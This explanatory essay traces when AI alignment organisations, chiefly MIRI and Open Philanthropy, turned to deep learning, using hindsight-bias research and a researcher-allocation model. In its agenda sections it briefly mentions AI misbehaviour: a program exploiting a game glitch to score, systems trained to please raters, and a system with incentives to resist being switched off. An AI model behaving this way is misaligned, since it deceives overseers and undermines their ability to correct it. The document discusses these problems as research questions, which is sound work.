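# How AI alignment organisations later explained the timing of their turn to deep learning

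## Which organisations are in question, and what was the turn to deep learning?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make advanced artificial intelligence do what people intend, even once it is more capable than they are. Its oldest organisations date from the early 2000s, when nobody knew what kind of program an advanced AI would be. Between 2012 and 2020, deep learning became the leading candidate. In deep learning, engineers train large neural networks on data instead of writing the rules themselves. During those years, some alignment researchers worked on mathematics meant to apply to any intelligent system, however it was built, while others worked on neural networks or funded people who did.

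Several of these organisations have since published retrospectives, meaning public statements about their own earlier strategy. A main question is when each organisation turned to deep learning, that is, when it shifted its forecasts, research or money towards AI built from trained neural networks.

### How people train a neural network

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining that year's physics prize for John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, traced the idea to the 1940s and to the neurons of the brain. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength (the "weight") of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes a number on. The units are arranged in layers. In a network that labels photographs, the pixels go in at the first layer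 and scores for the possible labels come out at the last. Before training, the weights are random, so the labels are useless.

Training corrects the weights. Engineers feed in an example whose answer they know and measure the error in the output. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight went up or down a little, and the training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If L is the error and η sets the size of the step, a weight w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w. This procedure is called gradient descent. After many steps the network may sort photographs very well, although no programmer has written down what a leopard looks like and nobody can easily read a description of one from the weights. Programmers don't write down anything resembling a goal inside a trained system either, and such a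 goal is just as hard to read from the weights, which is one reason alignment researchers care how people build AI.

Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers by this method. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific survey written for governments, deep learning began to emerge as the dominant approach in the early 2010s. All of today's general-purpose models use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

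### From AlexNet to ChatGPT

Six events recur in discussions of who should have seen what, and when.

In September 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, AlexNet, in a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, reprinted from 2012) reported that the right label was missing from the system's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The basic network had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards. The result showed that deep networks could beat hand-designed vision systems by a wide margin. The researchers also predicted that the results should improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

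The 2017 reprint has a new prologue, which is also a retrospective, but one by the winners. Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that most vision researchers had thought a system needed careful design by hand, and they called the change of mind "overdue". By their account, backpropagation had caused great excitement in the 1980s and then disappointed, because networks with many layers proved very hard to train. It took about twenty years to establish that these networks had needed more labelled data and computing power. That history gave people a reason to dismiss neural networks in 2010, but a weaker one after 2012.

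AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in a match that ended on 15 March 2016 (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). AlphaGo combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It showed that trained networks could outplay a champion at a game with far too many positions to search through. DeepMind's founders, writing for its parent company, Google, said that the result had surprised them too, but that a machine with the full range of human abilities was still a long way off.

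Earlier translation networks mostly read a sentence one word after another, so each step had to wait for the last. In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer, a design that relates all the words to each other at once, which lets many processors share the work. The transformer set a new single-model record for English-to-French translation after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. This showed that language networks could perform better and be trained with less computation, but the transformer matters more to this history because of what other people later built with it.

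In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could also answer questions, summarise and translate to some degree, which showed that training on one simple objective can produce general skills. It scored well below specialised systems on those tasks, but OpenAI expected the scores to rise with more data and computing power.

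**GPT-3, May 2020.** Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested that expectation with a model of 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many. Users could put a few examples of a new task in the prompt and often get competent answers without changing the weights. The model scored 71.2% on one set of trivia questions, ahead of systems trained specifically for that test and tested under the same conditions, but it still did poorly on some reading and inference tests. Brown and colleagues also found that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. Many readers took these results as evidence that scale by itself could produce new abilities.

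In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational model it had refined by having people rank the model's answers (OpenAI, 2022). The release showed the general public what researchers had been arguing about. It came after the years in dispute, but it matters for reading the accounts because retrospectives published since then were written for an audience that already knew how well neural networks had done.

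### The organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the oldest of the groups, and its timing has drawn the most argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to its own history (MIRI 2024), it first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities interested in existential risk, and in 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main work. It was small for most of the period, with expenses of $1.65 million in 2015 and about $6 million by 2019.

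Open Philanthropy is a funder that began in 2011 as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. It took that name in 2014 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has mostly given away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had far more money than MIRI. In 2019 it launched a Washington think tank on emerging technology with a single multi-year grant of $55 million, about nine times what MIRI spent that year. In 2016 it had given MIRI $500,000, after considering and rejecting a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years.

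Two of the organisations are university centres. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from its founding in 2005 until it closed in April 2024. It studied existential risks of all kinds, and between 2016 and 2020 its work on AI strategy and governance attracted far more citations than that of any other safety group. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Much of its research concerns how a machine could infer what people want from what they do. It spent about $2 million in 2019.

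The remaining groups are safety teams inside AI companies, chiefly DeepMind (founded in 2010, and part of Google since 2014) and OpenAI (founded in 2015). These teams were small parts of much larger enterprises, and their costs were included in the companies' budgets, so there is no figure to compare with MIRI's. Their colleagues were building the neural networks, so they hardly had to turn to deep learning. The relevant questions for them are how early the companies took safety seriously and how much they put into it.

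Some of the same people connected these organisations. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, it relied on four technical advisers. One was Dario Amodei, whose name appears on OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2 and later on the GPT-3 paper. Another was Paul Christiano, who also went on to work at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy chose newer MIRI papers for the review partly because Christiano might have collaborated on the older ones. So some of the outsiders who judged the theory-first approach had, or would soon have, a stake in the deep learning alternative.

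### Agent foundations and prosaic alignment

Agent foundations is MIRI's name for its mathematical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making, which it set out as an agenda in 2014. Around 2017 people often called the programme "highly reliable agent design", or HRAD. Of the five results that Open Philanthropy reviewed, four dealt with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about claims that logic settles but the reasoner has not worked out. Ordinary probability theory requires a perfectly consistent reasoner to give every provable statement a probability of 1 and every refutable one a probability of 0. The definition of π settles whether the digit in decimal place 10^100 is a 7, so the theory allows only 1 or 0 for that claim. But a machine without time to do the calculation should presumably assign it a probability of one in ten. Research on logical uncertainty looks for rules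 for making such estimates and revising them as the machine computes more. These rules would apply to any reasoner, including a neural network. That generality made the approach attractive, but it also led to the complaint that the work was remote from the systems people were building.

Christiano popularised the term "prosaic alignment" in 2016 for work on the assumption that advanced AI will come from roughly the machine learning methods already in use. One question for such work is how developers can train a system on human approval without teaching it to produce whatever looks good to the person approving. ChatGPT is an example of the problem. OpenAI's staff had people rank alternative answers, trained a second network to predict the rankings, and used the predictions as the reward in further training. OpenAI acknowledged that the people doing the ranking preferred long answers that looked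 comprehensive, and that the model became wordy as a result. Researchers can study the question through experiments on existing models, but the lessons may not carry over to much more capable ones.

Research priorities depended partly on forecasts of how AI would develop. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) within twenty years. This judgement was conditional and did not address how likely that scenario was. Some of the advisers also thought that versions of MIRI's approach could be valuable.

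The two camps are also not clearly divided. In May 2016 MIRI announced a machine learning agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", to run alongside its work on agent foundations. The research it began in 2017, most of which it never published, involved a good deal of engineering. Hiring programmers for that research was not a turn to deep learning, though, because they were looking for an alternative to gradient descent.

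### Late in what respect?

An organisation can be described as late to deep learning in any of three senses, which the retrospectives often do not distinguish. It may have been late in forecasting, if it did not expect neural networks to lead to advanced AI when the evidence already suggested they would. It may have been late in research, if its staff kept working on other problems after neural networks had become the likely route. Or it may have been late in funding, if it had money to give but was slow to fund safety work on neural networks.

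An organisation can be late to research or fund deep learning without having been late to forecast its importance. A research group may expect neural networks to prevail and still leave them to others with better skills. Open Philanthropy raised a similar doubt about MIRI's machine learning agenda, suggesting that MIRI's comparative advantage might shrink as its work came closer to standard machine learning. A funder may hold a sound forecast for years and find hardly anyone to fund, and in 2016 few people worked full-time on the risks of advanced AI. An organisation that proves it saw neural networks coming has therefore answered only the charge of late forecasting. If anything, an early forecast makes slow research or funding harder to excuse.

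Whether an organisation turned late also depends on the date one counts from. MIRI announced its machine learning agenda more than three and a half years after AlexNet, two months after AlphaGo and four years before GPT-3. The decision looks slow if the importance of deep learning became clear with AlexNet, prompt if it became clear with AlphaGo, and early if it became clear only with GPT-3.

The main retrospectives, in order of date, are:

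- **December 2020:** MIRI's strategy update, in which Nate Soares, its executive director, declared the research push of 2017 largely a failure.
- **January 2024:** MIRI's mission and strategy update, which covers the institute's whole history and its move towards policy and communications.
- **2024:** the final report of the Future of Humanity Institute, by Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers.
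- **2025:** Open Philanthropy's review of its work in 2024, from the months before it changed its name.

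## How can a past research strategy be judged without hindsight?

Anyone now judging when the importance of deep learning became clear already knows that it succeeded. Psychologists have measured how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement, and their results help set a fair standard for assessing the organisations' defences.

### What knowing the outcome does to a judge

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more foreseeable than it was. In the classic experiments, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He listed four possible outcomes. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a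 peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one outcome as the true one, with a different outcome for each group, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while students who believed the British had won put it at 57.2%. Belief in a Gurkha victory raised the estimate for that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across four events, and the estimate for the reported outcome was higher in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Learning how an event ended can legitimately teach a reader about its causes, but these groups can't all have been learning the truth, because they read the same passage and believed incompatible endings.

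The endings also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who believed the British had won gave much more weight than the others to a remark that British officers had learned caution after severe setbacks. A reader who knows about ChatGPT may likewise give more weight to the AlexNet paper's prediction about faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

Fischhoff then asked new groups to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending. Knowing it still added 9.2 points to the probability they gave that ending. The increase was 8.7 points when he asked students to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending. This task is close to what a critic of a past decision has to do. He also described a study of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. People estimated beforehand how likely various events were, and weeks or months later tried to recall their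 estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. An organisation's honest memory of its forecasts is therefore weak evidence of what it expected.

Later studies disagree about the size of the effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's experiment on ignoring the outcome with 890 people and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. It also confirmed, with 608 people, a similar bias about the results of scientific experiments, which *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) had reported. But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on ignoring the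 outcome with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference.

Hindsight bias is probably real, but too small to be a complete defence of a past strategy. If a critic now believes that deep learning had a 70% chance of leading to advanced AI as of 2015, a bias of the size Fischhoff measured might mean that the critic would have said 60% at the time. It would not turn 10% into 70%. The bias could be stronger for an outcome people have lived with for years than for an obscure war, though nobody has measured it for this case. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concluded that telling people about the bias has no discernible effect on it, but that helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it.

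### Good decisions that end badly

Even a judge who knows the exact odds a decision-maker faced can think worse of the decision because it failed, which psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said they should not, although those seven had shown the bias in their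 own ratings.

Another of their experiments is closer to a choice between research programmes. A man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. So people also rate a decision lower because the rejected option would have turned out well. Critics of agent foundations could make the same error, because they know how neural networks turned out.

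Outcome bias has held up better than hindsight bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave each of 692 people one version of the heart case. People rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure, by 1.10 standard deviations when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. The difference was still 0.64 among the 44 people who thought that outcomes should not count.

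A good decision can have a bad outcome. If an operation has an 8% death rate, a surgeon who performs it on a hundred patients will lose about eight of them, even though the reasons for operating were the same in every case. A decision to pursue a research programme can turn out badly in the same way, except that the programme is tried only once.

Baron and Hershey pointed out that an outcome is fair evidence of a decision's quality when the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead the judge. The first condition applies to MIRI, whatever its motives. Outsiders can assess the reasoning in its agent foundations papers directly, but they can't inspect most of the research it began in 2017, so they may reasonably give more weight to the failure of that research.

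### When "reasonable at the time" explains too much

A past strategy should be judged by whether it was reasonable ex ante, meaning justified by the evidence available when the organisation chose it. But an organisation can meet this standard too easily if it supplies the probabilities afterwards. As Fischhoff saw, nobody can disprove a claim that there was a 7% chance of nuclear war in the 1960s, because history rules out only an estimate of 100%. In the same way, the success of deep learning doesn't refute an organisation's later claim that it gave deep learning a 30% chance in 2015, or even a 5% chance.

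Appeals to uncertainty can protect a strategy in much the same way. In October 2017, MIRI quoted Yudkowsky's view that after the next breakthrough, people would still be about as unsure how many more were needed. He was writing about when advanced AI would arrive, and he concluded that people should act early. But an organisation that applied the argument to what kind of AI would arrive could keep the same plan whatever the results.

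A defence of a past strategy is worth more when outsiders can check it. There should be a record from the time of what the organisation expected. That expectation should fall within the range that informed people held then, or come with an argument for departing from it. The organisation should have divided its staff and money in a way that made sense given what it expected. As evidence came in, it should have changed its estimate or explained why the evidence wasn't relevant. An organisation that can't show these things may still have acted reasonably, but outsiders can't confirm that it did.

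### Ten researchers in 2015

An invented example shows what such a defence has to establish. Suppose that in 2015 an organisation has to divide ten researchers between theory and safety work on neural networks. Assume that the neural-network work is useful only if advanced AI comes from deep learning, which has probability p, and that theory is useful only if advanced AI comes from something else.

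If every researcher added the same amount, all ten should work on the likelier route. But the first people on a problem usually find the easiest results. Let the value of n researchers therefore be √n, so that four people achieve twice as much as one, not four times as much. With x people on neural networks, the expected value is

p√x + (1 − p)√(10 − x).

The expected value is highest when one more person would add the same amount on either side. This happens when x/(10 − x) = (p/(1 − p))², where x is the number of people working on neural networks. If p is 30%, x is about 1.6, and the best split in whole people is eight on theory and two on neural networks. If p is 70%, the best split is two on theory and eight on neural networks. An organisation that believed p was 70% but kept the best split for 30% would lose about 24% of the expected value.

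If deep learning then succeeds, the organisation that gave it a 30% chance will have had eight of its ten researchers on the wrong problem, even though that was the right allocation given its estimate. To fault the organisation, a critic has to show that 30% was too low given what was known in 2015.

The answer also depends on neglectedness, which is how few other people already work on a problem. Researchers elsewhere pick off the easy results too. If a of them do safety work on neural networks and b do theory, the expected value becomes

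p√(a + x) + (1 − p)√(b + 10 − x).

| Researchers elsewhere | Best split if p = 30% | Best split if p = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 theory, 2 neural networks | 2 theory, 8 neural networks |
| 40 on neural-network safety, none on theory | 10 theory, 0 neural networks | 8 theory, 2 neural networks |
| 10 on theory, none on neural-network safety | 7 theory, 3 neural networks | 0 theory, 10 neural networks |

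If forty people already work on neural-network safety, an organisation that expects deep learning to prevail should still assign eight of its ten researchers to theory. A sceptic about deep learning would choose the same split if nobody else were in the field.

But how neglected a kind of research looks depends on who counts as already doing it. Many people were building neural networks in 2015, but few of them were working on the risks of advanced AI. The builders should count only to the extent that their ordinary work also makes advanced systems safer. An organisation that counts the whole machine learning field will conclude that theory is neglected, when safety work on neural networks may have been just as neglected.

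The example also assumes that theory is useless if deep learning wins. MIRI would not have accepted this, because it intended its mathematics to apply to any reasoner. If theory instead keeps half its usefulness in that case, then at p = 70% the weight on theory rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the best split with nobody else in the field is five and five. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that theory would help much if deep learning won soon. This disagreement about usefulness can change the allocation as much as a disagreement about the forecast.

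### What an informed observer could know

How defensible was an estimate of 30%? The evidence changed a good deal between 2014 and 2018.

The best survey available in 2014 came partly from within the alignment field. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and published a short version of the results in 2014. They invited 549 people and received 170 replies. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, and artificial neural networks came fourth with 39.6%, well ahead of logic-based systems at 21.3%. Nearly a third chose methods that were still unknown. More than a third chose faster hardware and a similar share chose large datasets,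 the two things AlexNet's designers were waiting for.

These figures are shares of people who ticked a box, so 39.6% is not the probability that neural networks would prevail. The sample was also unbalanced, with 72 replies from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities) and only 29 from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. The first replies came within months of AlexNet, too soon for respondents to have absorbed its importance. Still, an observer in 2014 had good reason to take neural networks seriously, but little reason to think the matter settled. The median respondent gave even odds of AGI by 2040, which left plenty of time for a new method to appear. Putting the probability that neural networks would prevail at 30% would have been defensible.

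AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 raised the odds, and even Yudkowsky later counted it as a possible warning shot. But many scientists still distinguished deep learning from general intelligence. In January 2017 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, gave the Department of Defense a report titled *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. It describes the successes of deep learning as "unforeseen" and calls the method a tipping point in AI. JASON nevertheless expected deep learning to become a component of more complicated hybrid systems, and thought the recent breakthroughs might affect AGI "only modestly". It also warned that better chip manufacturing would no longer bring large gains in performance.

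An organisation that kept most of its staff on other approaches in early 2017 could cite this report in its favour, though an alignment group would have trouble doing so. JASON also wrote that most computer scientists found claims of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed", and alignment groups existed because their staff disagreed. They were entitled to disagree, but a group that rejects expert opinion about the danger can't then rely on the same experts' authority about deep learning. It needs its own reasons for having kept to other approaches.

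Public data on performance did not settle the question either. In January 2017, the data scientist Sarah Constantin noted in *Performance trends in AI* that accuracy on ImageNet, the photograph contest that AlexNet had won, jumped in 2012 and then levelled off. She also found that, for a fixed training time, doubling the number of graphics processors improved accuracy less than proportionally. MIRI's newsletter summarised her analysis as showing that deep learning had broken with earlier trends in image and speech recognition but not in strategy games or language.

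About three weeks later, Constantin (2017), in *More on progress in image recognition*, plotted the results differently. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it levels off as a system improves. If the error rate falls from 16% to 8%, then 4%, then 2%, accuracy gains eight points, then four, then two, although each step halves the remaining errors. Those steps are equal on a logarithmic scale, and Constantin found that progress on several image benchmarks was close to a straight line when plotted that way. If computing power also grows exponentially, each doubling of it goes with a constant percentage cut in errors, and she concluded that scaling up did not look like much of an obstacle. Constantin had thus found support in the ImageNet results first for a cautious reading and then for a hopeful one. In early 2017, informed people could reasonably have put deep learning's chances at 30% or at 70%.

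By 2018 there was better information about how fast developers were scaling up. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published that year, the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since AlexNet, or roughly tenfold a year. Most of the growth came from developers finding ways to run more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, so it continued despite the slowdown in chip manufacturing. OpenAI also noted that larger training runs had limited value between 2014 and 2016 because adding processors brought diminishing returns. Doubts about scale in 2015 therefore had some technical basis, but that basis had weakened by 2018.

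Even this trend supported opposite conclusions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, used it to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, in a version revised in February 2019, gave a gloomier reading, that if computing power had grown faster than people realised, each increase had produced less progress than they thought. A 300,000-fold rise is about eighteen doublings. If computing power had doubled only every two years, it would have doubled two and a half times in the five years after AlexNet. Spreading the same progress over eighteen doublings leaves about a seventh as much per doubling. The argument is sound, but it concerns the progress from each doubling, and developers were doubling computing power very quickly.

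Some people did expect neural networks to keep improving with scale, and the clearest examples were people who built them. AlexNet's designers predicted this in 2012, though only for image recognition, and by 2018 Brockman was making a much broader claim. They all had a stake in being right, so an outsider had grounds to discount their optimism. But by 2018 the 2012 prediction had been coming true for six years. An organisation that still gave deep learning a low probability at that point needed a specific argument about what larger networks would fail to do, and one whose estimate had not changed since 2014 needed to explain why.

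## What did MIRI say about neural networks between 2014 and 2018?

In 2014, MIRI took no public position on how people would build advanced AI. In 2016 it assigned half its research effort to the possibility that they would use something like deep learning, and in April 2017, three years before GPT-3, it wrote that this had become more likely. But MIRI doubted that anyone could align an AI trained by gradient descent, so the new research it began in 2017 included a search for another way to build advanced AI.

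### The 2014 agenda

MIRI released its agent foundations agenda on 23 December 2014, a little over two years after AlexNet, with a short post called *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) noted that nobody had a working design for a smarter-than-human system, and they thought most of the work of aligning such a system would have to wait for one. In the meantime, they proposed to study problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face, whether it arrived in ten years or in a hundred, and that few other people were working on. They left out program verification, the mathematical checking of software against its specification, because it already had an active research community.

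One of the agenda's six topics was decision theory. Suppose a program plays a single game against an exact copy of itself, and each can cooperate or defect. Each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. A program that treats the other's move as fixed will defect, so will its copy, and both will do badly. To do better, the program has to work out what its copy would do if the program itself cooperated, even though neither can affect the other. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a general theory of such questions that also covered an opponent that behaves the same way only 98% of the time. The puzzle is the same whether the programs are neural networks or hand-written code.

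Soares and Fallenstein compared the project to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by tracing every line of play to its end and working backwards. No computer can do this in full, but programmers can use the method as an ideal to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to find the equivalent for general intelligence before anyone built a smarter-than-human system.

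MIRI's agenda never mentions neural networks, though it discusses machine learning. They pointed out that nobody can write down a rule for recognising cats in photographs, but a program can learn to recognise them. They expected that an AI would have to learn human values in a similar way, and worried that it would learn the wrong lesson. For example, a system trained on scenes of happy people might build simple mechanical dolls that imitate happiness.

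The agenda was neutral about which methods would produce advanced AI. Soares and Fallenstein thought that "systems built from poorly understood heuristics" might reach superintelligence, but that people would probably be unable to align them. Large trained networks fit that description, so MIRI already had its main reason for avoiding neural networks in 2014, before it had said anything about how likely they were to succeed.

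The agenda's neutrality about methods was defensible that year because experts disagreed about what would lead to AGI. But the agenda doesn't give a probability for any method, so readers can't tell from it how seriously MIRI took deep learning at the time.

### The machine learning agenda of 2016

MIRI (2016) announced the machine learning agenda on 4 May in a post by Jessica Taylor, who led the work. Taylor wrote that recent progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks could be "very powerful and general". She wanted to know what alignment would require if such techniques produced AGI. Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch made up half of MIRI's team and planned to spend most of their time on this question for at least a year.

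The full agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), followed in July. It cited AlphaGo among other recent successes and set out eight problems. Most of the examples below come from Taylor's announcement in May.

| Problem | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity identification | A classifier has seen tanks only on cloudy days and other scenes only on sunny ones. Can it recognise a tank in sunshine as a doubtful case and ask a person? |
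| Human imitation | Can a system carry out a complex task, such as answering questions, the way a person would? |
| Informed oversight | A system writes a story. Can it also tell the human judge what the judge needs to know, such as whether it copied the story? |
| Environmental goals | Can a system aim to put a strawberry in the room, and not merely to make its sensors register one? |
| Conservative concepts | After studying 100 burritos, can a system make ordinary ones and avoid odd cases, such as tiny ones that cost less? |
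| Impact measures | Can a system build a house without tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials? |
| Mild optimisation | Can a system stop once it has done a job well enough? |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Can developers build a system that has no reason to resist being switched off? |

Many of these problems get worse as systems improve. A program that earns points in a video game may find a glitch that lets it score without playing properly, and a more capable program is more likely to find it. Taylor and colleagues therefore rejected solutions that depended on a system not knowing some fact it could discover. They wanted guarantees as strong as one that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

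The agenda was about machine learning, but its methods were still largely theoretical. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI contrasted it with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a proposal by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others to study practical safety problems in existing systems by experiment. MIRI placed its own agenda somewhere between that work and agent foundations. MIRI (2016) confirmed in August that the programme would take up about half of its research effort. It also raised the priority of two areas from the 2014 agenda, error tolerance (keeping a system safe and correctable when its designers have made mistakes) and value specification (giving it the right goals).

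Taylor described committing half the research effort to this work as preparation for a bad case rather than a large bet on deep learning. In a public question-and-answer session in October (MIRI 2016), she explained that the team had imagined knowing that AGI was about 20 years away and would use technology like deep learning. She agreed with Open Philanthropy that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within that time. In the comments on MIRI's fundraising post that month, she called the imagined case "a relatively pessimistic scenario", because researchers would have little time and developers would be using technology no better understood than deep learning. She was somewhat optimistic that things could still go well.

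Although half the team was officially working out how to make machine learning safe, Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, said in the same October session that the programme followed from hiring researchers with their own perspectives and was not "a shift in organizational strategy". In the fundraising post he wrote that MIRI was fairly pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless researchers developed methods with a firmer theoretical basis than machine learning. He hoped developers would replace machine learning and build the first general AI systems from the small range of designs that people could align at all.

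The programme achieved little. Taylor gave her reasons in a personal post in 2017, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS is short for the agenda's title). Her one concrete line of work, on ambiguity identification, looked like a dead end. She and her colleagues had thought about many of the other problems, but their understanding had improved only vaguely. Although she was officially in charge, she had mostly worked on other things, starting with logical induction, MIRI's new method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. She thought this had been the right choice, but admitted that it had made "the official story somewhat misleading". She does not say how LaVictoire and Critch divided their time. But if the programme's leader mostly worked on other things, MIRI's promise to give it half its research effort is poor evidence of what MIRI actually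 did.

Taylor blamed the difficulty of the problems and the way she had picked them. With logical uncertainty, researchers had felt strongly that a solution existed and could recognise a good one. With environmental goals, it wasn't clear that anyone could even state the problem mathematically. She also wrote that she leaned strongly towards theory, and that theory alone had not solved these problems. The failure is therefore little evidence about whether safety work on neural networks was possible in 2016, since it shows that a small group of theorists, working on it part of the time, did not get far.

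### Shorter timelines in April 2017

The clearest change in MIRI's forecasts appears in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), which reported that senior staff had concluded AGI might arrive sooner than they had thought. On average, researchers gave a "moderately higher" probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They still disagreed, and collectively saw a medium-to-high chance that it would take longer.

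AlphaGo was one of the reasons. MIRI was impressed that existing techniques had met "surprisingly few obstacles" when developers scaled them up to a game as hard as Go, though it did not think the program contained a large new idea. It concluded that matching human performance in other areas would take fewer conceptual breakthroughs than it had thought. MIRI was quicker to see this than the JASON scientists, who had reported three months earlier.

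MIRI also put more weight on AGI that shared features with the machine learning of the time. This follows from shorter timelines, since a new method has less chance of displacing the current one if AGI comes soon. MIRI said that it had already been moving in this direction and was now doing so "more quickly and confidently". It would be hard to argue that MIRI's 2017 forecast came late, but MIRI published only the direction in which its estimate had moved, not how likely it thought AGI was to come from deep learning.

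In the same update, Soares graded progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) according to the area's largest technical result. A table lists these grades beside his earlier predictions.

| Area | 2015: predicted, actual | 2016: predicted, actual | 2017: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
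| Vingean reflection | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |

Naturalised induction is the problem of how a reasoner that is part of the world can learn about that world. Vingean reflection concerns how a system can trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

MIRI counted most of its work on the machine learning agenda as error tolerance or value specification. Only these two areas fell short of Soares's predictions for 2016, with grades of 1 and 2 where he had predicted 3 for both. For 2017 he forecast a 1 in each. In the same document, MIRI raised its odds that AI would resemble machine learning and predicted the least possible public progress on the problems it had chosen for that case. Soares based the forecasts on how many hours researchers would spend in each area as well as on how hard he thought the problems were, so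 the low numbers may reflect a decision to work on other things as much as a judgement that the problems were intractable.

Soares was grading his own organisation, and the 2017 forecasts covered only research that MIRI intended to make public. The low grades for 2016 are still believable, because an organisation that depends on donations has little reason to invent disappointing results.

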